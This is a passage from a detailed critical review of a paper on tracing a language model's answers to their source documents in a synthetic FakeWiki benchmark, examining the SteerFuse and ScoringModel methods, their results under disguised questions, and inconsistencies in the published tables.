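The final score depends only on the text when λ = 1 and only on the activations when λ = 0. If λ is 0.8, a bridge article with a text z-score of 1.0 and an activation z-score of 3.0 gets a final score of 1.40. An anti-document with a text z-score of 1.3 and an activation z-score of 0.5 gets 1.14, so it ranks below the bridge article, though it would rank above it on text alone.

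Li and colleagues choose λ separately for each target model and query condition, using validation questions with known sources. The chosen values are mostly between 0.75 and 1.0. The method involves no training, but an auditor would still need some labelled examples of each kind of disguise to choose λ.

They also tried combining the two rankings using only positions, not scores. Recall@10 hardly changed, but Recall@1 could change a lot. For TinyLlama on clean questions, it was 58.3% with z-scores and 39.3% with positions.

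### The gains come from four of the nine models

SteerFuse reaches a mean Recall@10 of 42.3%, compared with 37.3% for the best baseline, and Li and colleagues report that it leads in 32 of 45 combinations of model and query condition. The results look very different from the overall average when the target models are split into two groups. The first group below is Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The group averages are calculated from the published scores for each model.

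| Query condition | All nine: best baseline | All nine: SteerFuse | Four models: best baseline | Four models: SteerFuse | Other five: best baseline | Other five: SteerFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 43.4 | 25.3 |
| RolePlay | 42.9 | 50.1 | 36.1 | 53.2 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| NoiseInjection | 36.7 | 47.0 | 23.5 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 48.2 |
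| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 43.9 | 44.5 | 40.9 |

For the other five models, SteerFuse is about level with the best baseline in four conditions and far behind under Obfuscate. It beats the best baseline by at most 2.0 points on these models.

The activations can't explain most of the gain in the first group either. On average, the combined score beats the better of its two parts by only 2.0 points, and Li and colleagues attribute about 96% of the improvement from fusion to the text score. (For those four models, the text score inside SteerFuse apparently performs much better than the MiniLM search among the baselines, which is a puzzle in itself.)

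Obfuscate is the exception, where the activation score adds about 7.5 points. SteerFuse still loses there on average. A likely reason is that its text score uses the scrambled question as well as the answer, although MiniLM does far better under Obfuscate with the answer alone.

Li and colleagues interpret the 7.5 points as a sign that internal evidence helps most when a disguise distorts the wording. A simpler explanation is that the activation score doesn't use the question, so scrambling the question doesn't affect it. When a scrambled question makes a search less accurate, adding any reasonable answer-only score should help, even if the score has nothing to do with the target model. To separate the two explanations, one could replace the activation score with MiniLM's answer-only score and tune λ in the same way. If the gain were as large, there would be no reason to attribute it to the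 model's internals.

### The same answer always gets the same score

The implemented formula represents the answer only by the output rows of its tokens, so disguising the question can affect a document's activation score only by changing the words of the answer. Suppose the model replies "Maren Tolk" to the plain question, to the ferryman's riddle and to a request to repeat the words "Maren Tolk". It might have recalled the name in the first case, guessed it in the second and copied it in the third. Each document's activation score is the same in all three cases, and would be the same if a person had typed the name.

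The expected row's weights are the probabilities the model computed while answering. It was the only part of the ranking formula that depended on the model's state at that moment. Without it, SteerFuse can't detect whether the model drew on the bridge article, another article or no article.

Different questions with the same answer also get the same activation ranking. If one user asks what the Ostrel Bridge was made of and another asks which wood a fictional violin maker preferred, and the model answers "larch" both times, only the text score distinguishes the two cases.

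The document's direction comes from the target model, so training on the document may have affected it. A model that has learned the bridge article may predict "Maren" right after "The Ostrel Bridge was designed by". It may make the same prediction in an anti-document, where the next words are "Jorun Vell", and the anti-document would then score higher for an answer it contradicts. A paraphrase written after training would score higher for the same reason, and the model can compute a direction for any text, so a high score doesn't show that a document was in the training data.

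An auditor could test how much training on FakeWiki matters by computing the document directions and output rows with the model from before that training, then ranking the documents for the same answers. If recall stayed the same, the activation score would be matching words without using anything the model had learned from the corpus. Li and colleagues don't report this test.

Even the exact patching score would not measure influence, because patching changes the model's activations, not its training data. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) also uses activations but is meant to estimate the effect of training on a document. It assigns the training examples to many overlapping subsets. For each subset, it trains a small steering operator, which uses the model's hidden states to shift its predictions roughly as further training on that subset would. It then records how much each operator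 changes the loss on the case under study. If "Tolk" becomes more probable mainly under the operators whose subsets contain the bridge article, the article gets a high influence score.

In the largest setting, Dagli and colleagues use 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples. The operators act on the hidden states from the question and answer, so the method can trace the same answer to different sources when the question changes. Its scores are still estimates, because it trains the operators to predict each subset's text better instead of retraining the model. To recover millions of scores from 1,000 measurements, the method must also assume that influences add up and that only a few examples matter for each prediction. The second assumption fits a fact found in a single article better than one repeated in many.

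## Training a ranker on the model's hidden states

SteerFuse compares raw hidden states, although most of what goes into a document's average is unrelated to the fact an auditor is looking for. ScoringModel, Li and colleagues' other method, trains a small network on answers with known sources to emphasize the relevant part. Its mean Recall@10 is 52.2%, compared with 42.3% for SteerFuse and 37.3% for the best baseline.

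### One network for answers and documents

ScoringModel needs one list of numbers for the answer and one for each document. Li and colleagues tried three ways of making these lists:

- **Hidden states:** the target model's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the response or the document.
- **Text:** MiniLM's embedding of the question plus the answer, or of the document.
- **Both:** the two lists joined end to end.

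A two-layer network then converts each list x into a shorter one:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first step produces 2,048 numbers, and the second reduces them to 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the network has about 9.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the model. The target model doesn't change while the network trains.

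The score of document D for response r is

s(r, D) = cosine similarity of f(x_r) and f(x_D), divided by 0.05

Answers and documents pass through the same network, so ScoringModel learns to compare them rather than learning a fixed list of sources. It can therefore score articles it wasn't trained on, which the FakeWiki test requires.

Training can help a ranker use information that is already in the hidden states but barely affects their similarity. Suppose two numbers represent each text, the first for its topic and the second for its designer. The answer and the bridge article are both (5, 1), and the anti-document, which names a different designer, is (5, −1). The anti-document's cosine similarity with the answer is 24/26, or 0.92, because the topic dominates. If the network divides the first number by five, the answer becomes (1, 1) and the anti-document (1, −1), and their similarity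 drops to zero.

### Training against near-misses

Each training example gives the network an answer to a plain question, one valid source, and several wrong documents. Some of the wrong documents are sources for other answers in the same batch of 128, some are close matches from an embedding search, and some are anti-documents.

The network trains on a loss called InfoNCE, which treats the scores as if the task were to pick the source from a line-up:

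loss = −ln [ e^(score of the source) / sum of e^(score) over all documents in the line-up ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the source. Here is one line-up for the answer "Maren Tolk", with invented cosines:

| Document | Cosine | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel Bridge article | 0.62 | 12.4 | 0.690 |
| Its anti-document | 0.58 | 11.6 | 0.310 |
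| An unrelated text | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.0002 |

The loss is −ln 0.690, or about 0.37. Almost all of it comes from the anti-document. Removing the anti-document would reduce the loss to about 0.0002, while removing the unrelated text would leave it at 0.37.

The probabilities also determine what the network learns from the example. The loss rises with a wrong document's score at a rate equal to that document's probability, so the training step pushes the anti-document's score down about 2,000 times as hard as the unrelated text's. The difference is this large because the scores are divided by 0.05, a setting called the temperature. With a temperature of 1, the three probabilities would be 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25, and much of the training would go toward lowering the score of a text that is already easy to reject.

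If training widens the gap between the article and its anti-document from 0.04 to 0.20, the loss drops to about 0.02. The network could achieve that by learning to detect whether a document names Tolk, which is the aim. But anti-documents are always wrong answers in training, so it could also learn to mark down any article that reads as if someone had removed the details. Li and colleagues report no version trained without anti-documents, so it is unclear how much the anti-documents help or why.

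Training lasts up to eight passes through the data. After each pass, Li and colleagues rank the full candidate corpus for a held-out set of clean questions, and keep the version of the network with the best Recall@10. The network trains only on answers to clean questions, so the disguised conditions test it on both unfamiliar articles and unfamiliar ways of asking.

An auditor with a different corpus would need similar training pairs. The auditor could write questions about some of the documents and put them to the target model, but if the documents are real, the model might have learned the answers elsewhere.

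### Results by query condition

The table gives Recall@10 averaged over the nine target models. As before, the baseline is the best of eleven searches for each model and condition.

| Query condition | Best baseline | ScoringModel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 77.2 | 21.5 |
| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 44.4 | 5.3 |
| RolePlay | 42.9 | 62.5 | 19.6 |
| NoiseInjection | 36.7 | 59.2 | 22.5 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 | 5.7 |

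ScoringModel beats the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. Three of the four exceptions are under Obfuscate, where a plain MiniLM search using only the answer does better for Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The fourth is TinyLlama under Indirect.

Chance variation in training can't explain gains of around 20 points. Li and colleagues trained each configuration three times, and the standard deviation between runs averaged less than one point in every condition except Obfuscate. The 5.3-point gain on Obfuscate is less certain because the standard deviation there averaged 2.1 points and reached 4.4 for one model.

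A higher score in every condition doesn't mean that the method copes better with disguises. Dividing each disguised score by the Clean score gives the share of its performance that a method keeps:

| Query condition | Best baseline | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscate | 70% | 58% |
| RolePlay | 77% | 81% |
| NoiseInjection | 66% | 77% |
| Indirect | 22% | 23% |

By this measure, ScoringModel is clearly more robust than ordinary search to filler and slightly more robust to a persona. When the question is indirect, it loses as large a share of its performance as ordinary search does, and when the words are scrambled, it loses a larger share. Most of its improvement on indirect questions therefore comes from performing better on plain questions to begin with.

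The gains also vary by model. Over the four disguised conditions, they range from 17.0 to 26.9 points for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.4 to 10.9 points for the other five. The difference comes mostly from the baselines, which average 25.5% for the first group and 38.4% for the second. ScoringModel's average is almost the same for the two groups, at 46.3% and 45.7%. Li and colleagues instead take the variation as a sign that larger models' hidden states contain more recoverable information about sources.

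These averages also don't show what the hidden states contribute. For each target model, Li and colleagues chose one of the three inputs based on its score on clean validation questions. They don't list the choices, so some of the results could come from a network that never used a hidden state.

### When hidden states help

Li and colleagues compare the three inputs directly, averaging results over the nine models. They repeat the comparison after adding MiniLM's question-plus-answer score to ScoringModel's, just as SteerFuse adds a text score.

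| Query condition | Best input on its own | Best input with the text score added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Text | Text remains competitive |
| Obfuscate | Hidden states, by a wide margin | Hidden states |
| RolePlay | Both, by a small margin | Hidden states |
| NoiseInjection | Hidden states and both, about level | Hidden states |
| Indirect | Text | Text |

The result under Obfuscate looks like the best evidence for using hidden states. A ranker given hidden states finds the source more than three times as often as one given the text, and about twice as often as one given both. Li and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry information about the source that depends less on wording.

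However, the text input contains the question, which is probably scrambled under Obfuscate. Leaving the question out roughly triples the recall of the untrained MiniLM search, a similar effect that requires no hidden states. If the hidden-state input covers only the response, its advantage may come from leaving out the scrambled question. A fair comparison would train the same network on MiniLM's embedding of the answer alone, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

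Giving the network both inputs halves its score under Obfuscate. The network trains only on clean questions, where the text input works best, so it probably learns to rely on that input and relies on it just as much when the question is scrambled.

Adding the text score after training avoids this problem. On average, it raises Recall@10 by 5.5 points over the better of ScoringModel and the MiniLM search. Most of the benefit is in the milder disguises, with gains of 9.5 points under RolePlay and 8.6 under NoiseInjection, compared with 2.7 on Clean and 1.0 under Indirect. The weight on the text score is mostly between 0.35 and 0.55, but usually at least 0.75 in SteerFuse, so the trained hidden-state score is much more useful than SteerFuse's untrained one.

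Hidden states lead in the right-hand column partly because of the set-up. A network that already uses MiniLM's embedding gains little from a second score based on the same embedding, while a network that uses hidden states gains a different kind of evidence. The comparison supports combining hidden states with MiniLM's embedding, but it doesn't show that hidden states would be better for an auditor who could use only one.

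Text embeddings work better than hidden states as input to the ranker on indirect questions, even though a trace inside the model would be most valuable there. Suppose the model is given the ferryman's question, infers that it is about the Ostrel Bridge, and answers "Tolk". The word "bridge" appears nowhere in the text, but the hidden states that produced the answer might well reflect the bridge. If they do, an input made from them should beat any text embedding.

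The low score under Indirect has several possible explanations. The model may often fail to identify the bridge, leaving no trace of it in the hidden states. When the model does identify it, averaging the states may blur the trace. Li and colleagues may also have computed the states from the response without the question, since they say only that the average covers "the response side". In that case, as with SteerFuse, only the wording of the answer would matter. The low score therefore doesn't rule out a trace in the states that produced the answer, but the published comparison gives no evidence of one under Indirect, where it would be most useful.

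### Why averaged hidden states might keep the content

It is reasonable to expect hidden states to depend less on wording than the text does, and independent evidence supports this. For example, "Maren Tolk designed the Ostrel Bridge" and "The crossing at Ostrel is Tolk's work" share only a few words. A model represents them quite differently in its first layers but can represent them more similarly in later ones.

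Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this with roughly 2,000 sentences and their paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". At each layer, they checked whether sentences that were close neighbours had paraphrases that were also close neighbours. A score of 0 means the sentences' neighbours are unrelated to the paraphrases' neighbours, and a score of 1 means the nearest neighbours always match.

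In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the score was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Averaging the hidden states of several tokens raised it further, though it lowered the score for pairs of sentences with the same grammar but different meanings. Both effects make sense, because an average discards word order, which paraphrases change and grammar depends on. Results were similar for two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

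The same experiments suggest why a simple trained network could use this content. For each sentence, the team averaged the hidden states of its translations into six languages to get a direction that represents its meaning and little of its English wording. Removing that direction from the hidden states of the sentence and its paraphrase made those states much less similar. If simple arithmetic can remove part of the meaning along a direction, the first layer of a network like ScoringModel can also strengthen that part.

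Paraphrases usually share some words, so word overlap could explain part of their similarity. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) checks this by comparing paraphrases with inputs that contain the same words in scrambled order, although it measures agreement between different models. The paraphrases overtake the scrambled inputs within the early layers, so shared words are not the whole explanation.

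Averaging over tokens therefore seems a sound choice, but using the final layer does not. In the paraphrase experiments, the similarity did not clearly drop until the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task in a large test of text embeddings, with average gains of 2 to 16%, and that the best layer was often near the middle. *Where meaning lives* (2026) covers 58 features of word meaning in ten models and reports that the final layer was rarely the best place to recover them.

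The final layer still contains some of a text's meaning. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3's hidden states for passages from novels with those for their translations. The two matched best in the central layers, but they still matched better at the last layer than at the first. Averaging many tokens worked better than using the last token alone.

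Li and colleagues describe the hidden-state input as coming from the final layer in one place and from "a selected layer" in another. If they used the final layer, a different layer may give better scores than those published. Testing this would require only one more run over the documents and answers and retraining the small network.

FakeWiki is a harder task than matching paraphrases, though. A paraphrase has the same meaning as the original sentence, whereas "Maren Tolk" is one detail of a 500-word article. An average that captures the article's overall meaning will be almost identical for the anti-document, which differs in only a few facts. The evidence on paraphrases therefore explains how a ranker could use hidden states to find the right topic under a disguise, but much less about how it could find the document that contains the fact.

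### Reading facts from hidden states when the wording changes

Even if the hidden states preserve the content, a ranker trained on plain questions may not find it. The closest research is on *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property of a text, such as whether it is true, from a model's hidden states. ScoringModel has a different task, matching an answer to one document among thousands. But like a probe, it can rely on anything that merely happened to accompany the right answer in training.

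*Structured but Silent* (2026) gives the most encouraging result. It uses hidden states to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, and compares them with word counts, short word sequences and text embeddings. Two of the models belong to the same releases as FakeWiki's targets. The table gives joint accuracy on ordinary requests and on 220 requests with misleading surface cues:

| Input to the classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
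|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Hidden states, Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Text embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The advantage of hidden states over text embeddings grows from about 10 points to more than 20 when the question's wording is misleading, but their own score still drops by around 30 points. Similarly, the trained method in ScoringModel stays ahead when the question is disguised but still does worse than on undisguised questions.

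Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reached a more negative conclusion about facts. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and measured success with the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states reached an AUC of at least 0.96. The team then altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, reversing the order of clauses or translating them, and trained and tested new probes on the altered versions.

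The AUC fell as the statements became less probable under the model. The new probes were trained on the altered text, so the true and false statements must have become harder to separate in the hidden states themselves. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in their usual form. Translation lowered the AUC especially far without making the text less probable, although the studies of translated sentences found that overall meaning carries over well. Both results can be right, because a hidden state can preserve what a sentence is about while losing a clear sign of whether it is true.

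That distinction matters for FakeWiki because recognising the bridge under a disguise depends on the subject, while choosing between the article and its anti-document depends on a specific fact. The findings of Haller and colleagues suggest that the second ability is more fragile. However, they took hidden states only from the last token of each statement and did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are difficult to generate reliably. The decline also ranged from almost nothing in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to a steep fall in Llama 3.1 70B.

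A probe trained on one wording and tested on another is closer to ScoringModel's situation. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports such a test for a direction that separates honest from dishonest responses. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions it was between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five model architectures, including 0.58 to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC as much as translating the question into another language and back. Something other than sensitivity to wording may also have contributed to the fall, because otherwise the larger changes should have lowered the AUC more.

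### What role-play adds

Personas that the model itself adopts are a harder test than FakeWiki's RolePlay, but research on them shows clearly how a readout can go wrong.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and also as ordinary assistants. They then tested whether probes from earlier work could identify the false answers. Most did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers always came with a persona in the prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona.

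When the team placed both answers after the same persona prompt, two of these probes dropped from 0.86 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.33. Two others barely changed. A further test showed what some of the probes had been tracking. The prompt asked for the answer in square brackets, and the team compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4, which means that they mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful because it followed the instruction. (The exception was a probe that worked in reverse on several of the other tests.)

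The information was still in the hidden states. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the model was instructed to answer falsely, so that the true answer was not always the one that followed instructions. The probe reached 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The older probes had failed largely because of their training data.

ScoringModel's training data has a similar gap. The network learns from anti-documents that a document on the right topic is not necessarily the source, but every training question names its subject plainly. If the input includes the question, the network can learn to depend on the name "Ostrel Bridge", which may be missing from an indirect question. The same can happen when the input is hidden states, if they cover the question or if the model's answers repeat the name.

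*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that testing what a probe measures requires cases where the possible targets differ. FakeWiki already contains such cases in its anti-documents and retro-generated documents. Reporting where ScoringModel ranks each kind of document, for each input and each query condition, would show how much it depends on topic.

Li and colleagues could also train the network on disguised questions about the training articles, then test it on disguised questions about the other articles. If recall under Indirect rose well above 17.7%, it would mean that the hidden states or text embeddings contain usable evidence that the network missed when trained on clean questions. If recall stayed about the same, the more likely causes would be that the target model answered wrongly or that averaging removed the fact.

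## What the reported gains rest on

Li and colleagues report two versions of their main result. The abstract on Microsoft's website covers seven searches and puts the best baseline at 35.0%, while the paper covers eleven and puts it at 37.3%. ScoringModel's average gain on disguised questions is 15.7 points in the abstract and 13.2 in the paper.

The abstract probably describes an earlier draft. BGE-base and Contriever, each used with and without the question, account for four of the eleven searches. If we leave them out and average the best score from the other seven for each model and query condition, we get 35.7%. That is close to 35.0% but doesn't match it, so some scores or the way of choosing the best search must have changed too.

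Li and colleagues posted their web page on 12 May 2026 and last changed it the next day. It links to the paper but not to any code. The paper mentions an anonymized release containing the benchmark data, prompts and evaluation code. Anyone who has it could recompute the scores. Readers can find inconsistencies in the published tables but can only infer what caused them.

### One search, two levels of success

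With plain questions, MiniLM's question-plus-answer search finds 61 to 77% of the sources for TinyLlama, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only 29 to 41% for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The questions and the corpus are the same for all nine models, and only the answers differ. BGE-base's scores make it unlikely that the second group gave worse answers.

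The table shows results on Clean. The first-place share is Recall@1 divided by Recall@10, which is how often a source that reaches the top ten ranks first.

| Method | Four models: Recall@10 | Four models: first-place share | Other five: Recall@10 | Other five: first-place share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, question + answer | 35.7 | 26–28% | 68.7 | 67–74% |
| BGE-base, question + answer | 39.5 | 26–29% | 38.7 | 27–29% |
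| SteerFuse | 69.5 | 65–75% | 69.0 | 67–74% |

BGE-base searches with the same questions and answers as MiniLM and does about equally well on both groups of models. If poor answers had halved MiniLM's recall, they should have hurt BGE-base too. The first-place shares are stronger evidence, because MiniLM's shares on the four models resemble BGE-base's on every model and are quite different from MiniLM's own on the other five.

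The most likely explanation is that the tables combine two rounds of evaluation with different rules. The first round would cover BGE-base and Contriever on all nine models, and the other searches on the four models. The second would cover the original seven searches on the other five models, and SteerFuse and ScoringModel on all nine. The fine-tuned embedding search's first-place shares fit this division, at 28–33% on the four models and 55–67% on the five.

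The rules may have differed in how many documents counted as correct. A search that only recognised the topic of the Ostrel Bridge would put a correct document first two thirds of the time if the paraphrase counts, but only a third of the time if it doesn't. MinHash's near-chance scores offer some support for this explanation. They are more than three times as high on the five models as on the four, roughly the ratio expected if three documents counted for the five and one for the four. A difference in the number of correct documents wouldn't easily explain why MiniLM's Recall@10 drops by half, so the candidate lists may also have differed.

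The SteerFuse results suggest the same thing. On Clean, SteerFuse scores within 1.2 points of the MiniLM search for each of the five models, but 29 to 37 points above it for each of the four. The activations add little to SteerFuse on average, so this larger gain is hard to explain unless its text score performs far better on the four models than the baseline search listed in the tables.

### What a consistent baseline would leave

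The doubtful baselines matter because the same four models show the largest gains. On disguised questions, ScoringModel beats the best search by an average of 20.7 points for these models and 7.3 points for the other five.

SteerFuse can roughly substitute for the missing scores because its results show no such split. If we compare ScoringModel with the higher of SteerFuse and the best search for each model and condition, the gains on disguised questions shrink to 7.9 points for the four models and 6.8 for the five. The average over all nine falls from about 13 points to 7.3.

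This substitute may make the gains look too small, because SteerFuse uses the target model's activations and Li and colleagues tune its mixing weight on disguised validation questions, which they don't do for ScoringModel. But BGE-base and Contriever might score higher under the other set of rules, which would reduce the gains further. The 7.3-point estimate could therefore be too low or too high. Even so, the two groups would probably look much more alike under one set of rules than they do in the paper.

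Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, because ScoringModel still gains 18.9 points over SteerFuse on its disguised questions, the largest gain for any model in this comparison. For Mistral-7B, the gain falls from 17.0 points to 1.3 against SteerFuse.

### Do larger models keep more of a trace?

The larger gains on larger models don't establish that those models' hidden states contain more recoverable information about sources, as Li and colleagues infer they do. ScoringModel gains 26.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 for Llama-3.2-1B, the two Llama models at the extremes, but its own scores for them are 51.1% and 49.2%, only 1.9 points apart. The other 20.2 points of the 22.1-point difference in gains come from the baseline, which is 24.2% for the larger model and 44.4% for the smaller one. Nearly all of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from how well the ordinary searches score, and Llama-3.1-8B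 is one of the four models with doubtful search scores.

ScoringModel's own results are better evidence, and they show no clear effect of model size. Its average on disguised questions is higher for Llama-3.2-1B than for Llama-2-7B (42.0%) or Mistral-7B (41.5%), which are several times larger. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is 8.8 points, less than half the gain for Llama-2-7B, which is about the same size. Under Indirect, Llama-3.2-1B scores highest of the nine models at 21.8%, practically level with Qwen3-8B at 21.6%.

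Model size may have a small effect within one family. The average rises from 49.2% to 49.4% to 51.1% as the Llama 3 models grow from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters. But larger models could also give more correct answers, which would make their sources easier to find even if the hidden states held no better trace of them. Li and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy. They could test their claim by training ScoringModel on hidden states alone for several sizes of one model family and comparing the scores only on questions that every size answers correctly.

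### Signs that the input changed between tables

ScoringModel's Recall@5 and Recall@10 scores don't fit well with the stated procedure, which is to choose one input for each target model using clean questions and keep it for every disguise.

For Llama-2-7B under Obfuscate, ScoringModel places a valid source first for 4.9% of the answers, in the top five for 9.3%, and in the top ten for 40.4%. This would mean that the first valid source ranks between sixth and tenth for 31.1% of the answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures are 40.5%, 53.9% and 59.5%, which fit the usual pattern of most successes being near the top.

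Five other models show a similar jump, and the condition in which it occurs depends on the model:

| Target model | Clean: top 5 | Clean: top 10 | Obfuscate: top 5 | Obfuscate: top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 73.7 | 78.2 | 4.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 77.2 | 14.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.5 | 76.9 | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.0 | 76.5 | 41.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 54.7 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 33.2 |
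| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 76.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 |

The jump is under Obfuscate for the first three models, and under Clean and Indirect for the last three. Under Indirect, for example, Llama-3.2-1B goes from 6.7% to 21.8%. This matches Li and colleagues' direct comparison of the inputs, in which text worked best on Clean and Indirect and hidden states worked best under Obfuscate. The Recall@5 scores therefore look as if they came from a text ranker for the first three models and a hidden-state ranker for the last three. The Recall@10 scores look as if they came from whichever input was better in each condition.

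A single ranker could produce such a jump if it regularly placed five wrong documents above the source, but it would be odd for that to happen to three models only with scrambled questions and to three others mainly with plain and indirect ones. Random variation between training runs is not a plausible cause either. For Llama-2-7B under Obfuscate, the standard deviation of Recall@10 over three runs was 0.7 points.

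The averages also imply that some of the Obfuscate results come from rankers that used hidden states, although text was the strongest input on the clean questions that were supposed to decide the choice. Hidden states did more than three times as well as text under Obfuscate. If the procedure had simply chosen text for all nine models, the reported Obfuscate average of 44.4% would mean that hidden states scored above 133%.

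If Li and colleagues chose the input separately for each condition, the comparison of Recall@10 with the best search would still be reasonably fair, because they also choose the best search separately for each condition. But the results would not show that a single ranker, chosen on plain questions, works for every disguise. An auditor would need to know how a question was disguised before choosing a ranker.

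The choice affects the results most in the two conditions that matter most for the idea of an internal trace. This table gives averages over the nine models, with the search scores as published:

| Query condition | Top 5: best search | Top 5: ScoringModel | Gain in top 5 | Gain in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.1 | 66.9 | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| Obfuscate | 35.6 | 31.7 | −3.9 | 5.3 |
| RolePlay | 37.9 | 56.3 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
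| NoiseInjection | 32.6 | 53.5 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Indirect | 10.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

At the stricter cut-offs, the same trend holds for personas and filler, but the ranker does worse than the best search under Obfuscate, and its lead nearly disappears under Indirect. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trend holds at these cut-offs. Across all models and conditions, the ranker beats the best search in 34 of 45 cases in the top five, compared with 41 in the top ten.

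### The same ranker with only the answer's text

Even if the tables were consistent, the comparison would lack two controls. One is a ranker trained on MiniLM's embedding of the answer alone, which would test whether hidden states do better under Obfuscate only because their input leaves out the scrambled question.

For the five models with normal-looking search scores, untrained MiniLM search using only the answer already averages 43.4% under Obfuscate, compared with 42.1% for ScoringModel. If training a ranker on the answer text improved on that search even slightly, there would be no case for using hidden states with those models in this condition.

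If the trained answer-only ranker matches the one using hidden states, an auditor could get the same recall under Obfuscate without access to the target model. If the hidden-state ranker still has higher recall, the hidden states contain something useful that MiniLM's embedding of the answer lacks. But if they were computed with the question also in the model's input, they can carry information from the question into the answer's tokens. Before crediting the answer itself, Li and colleagues would have to recompute the hidden states with the answer alone, or give both rankers the question.

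Even if hidden states outperformed MiniLM, that would not show that the model remembered the source. An 8-billion-parameter model may be better than MiniLM at recognizing that an answer and an article are about the same thing, whether or not it was trained on the article.

### A model that never read the corpus

The second control would separate the effect of what the model memorized from the effect of processing the text it is given. Like the test suggested for SteerFuse, it uses the target model from before exposure. Li and colleagues could give this earlier version the exposed model's answers, compute new hidden states for the answers and documents, and retrain the small network on those states. The earlier version would only have to process "Maren Tolk" and the candidate articles, without having learned who designed the Ostrel Bridge.

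If recall stays the same, the ranker is still a useful search tool, but its success is no evidence that the model keeps a trace of its sources.

Such a result has a precedent in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), which applies four attribution methods to untrained image classifiers with random parameters. The scores from TRAK, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues reran on language models, were still informative, and they improved when the researchers combined more random networks, as they do with trained ones. A method can thus find relevant training examples through a model without using anything the model has learned. The classifiers were small and most of the methods were gradient-based, so the result doesn't predict what would happen on FakeWiki, but it shows why the control is necessary.

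If recall falls sharply with the unexposed model, exposure must have changed the hidden states in a way that helps the ranker. This could be because the exposed model remembers the bridge article. It could also be because three passes through thousands of invented encyclopedia articles made the model better at processing that kind of text, including articles it had never seen.

Li and colleagues could distinguish the two by training one copy of the model on half the articles and a second copy on the other half. Both copies would be familiar with the style, but only one would have been trained on the article about the Ostrel Bridge. That copy would answer the question, and both copies would then process the answer and all the candidate documents. If the bridge article ranks higher with the copy trained on it, and the same holds for articles across both halves, the ranker is using memory of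 particular documents. An article and its anti-document would have to go into the same half, because otherwise the ranker could succeed just by detecting which of the two the model had been trained on.

Without these controls, the results support a narrower claim, similar to the one *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes for its own method. That method looks for training texts that the model represents similarly to its output, and the paper explicitly claims similarity, not influence. Its scores describe the model's own representations because they come from the encoder the model uses for its predictions. ScoringModel instead adds a separately trained network between the hidden states and the score, and the target model never uses that network when it answers. A high score therefore means that this network has learned to match the answer with the document. It might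 also be able to match them using the hidden states of a model that had read neither.

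## What other tracing methods find when the wording changes

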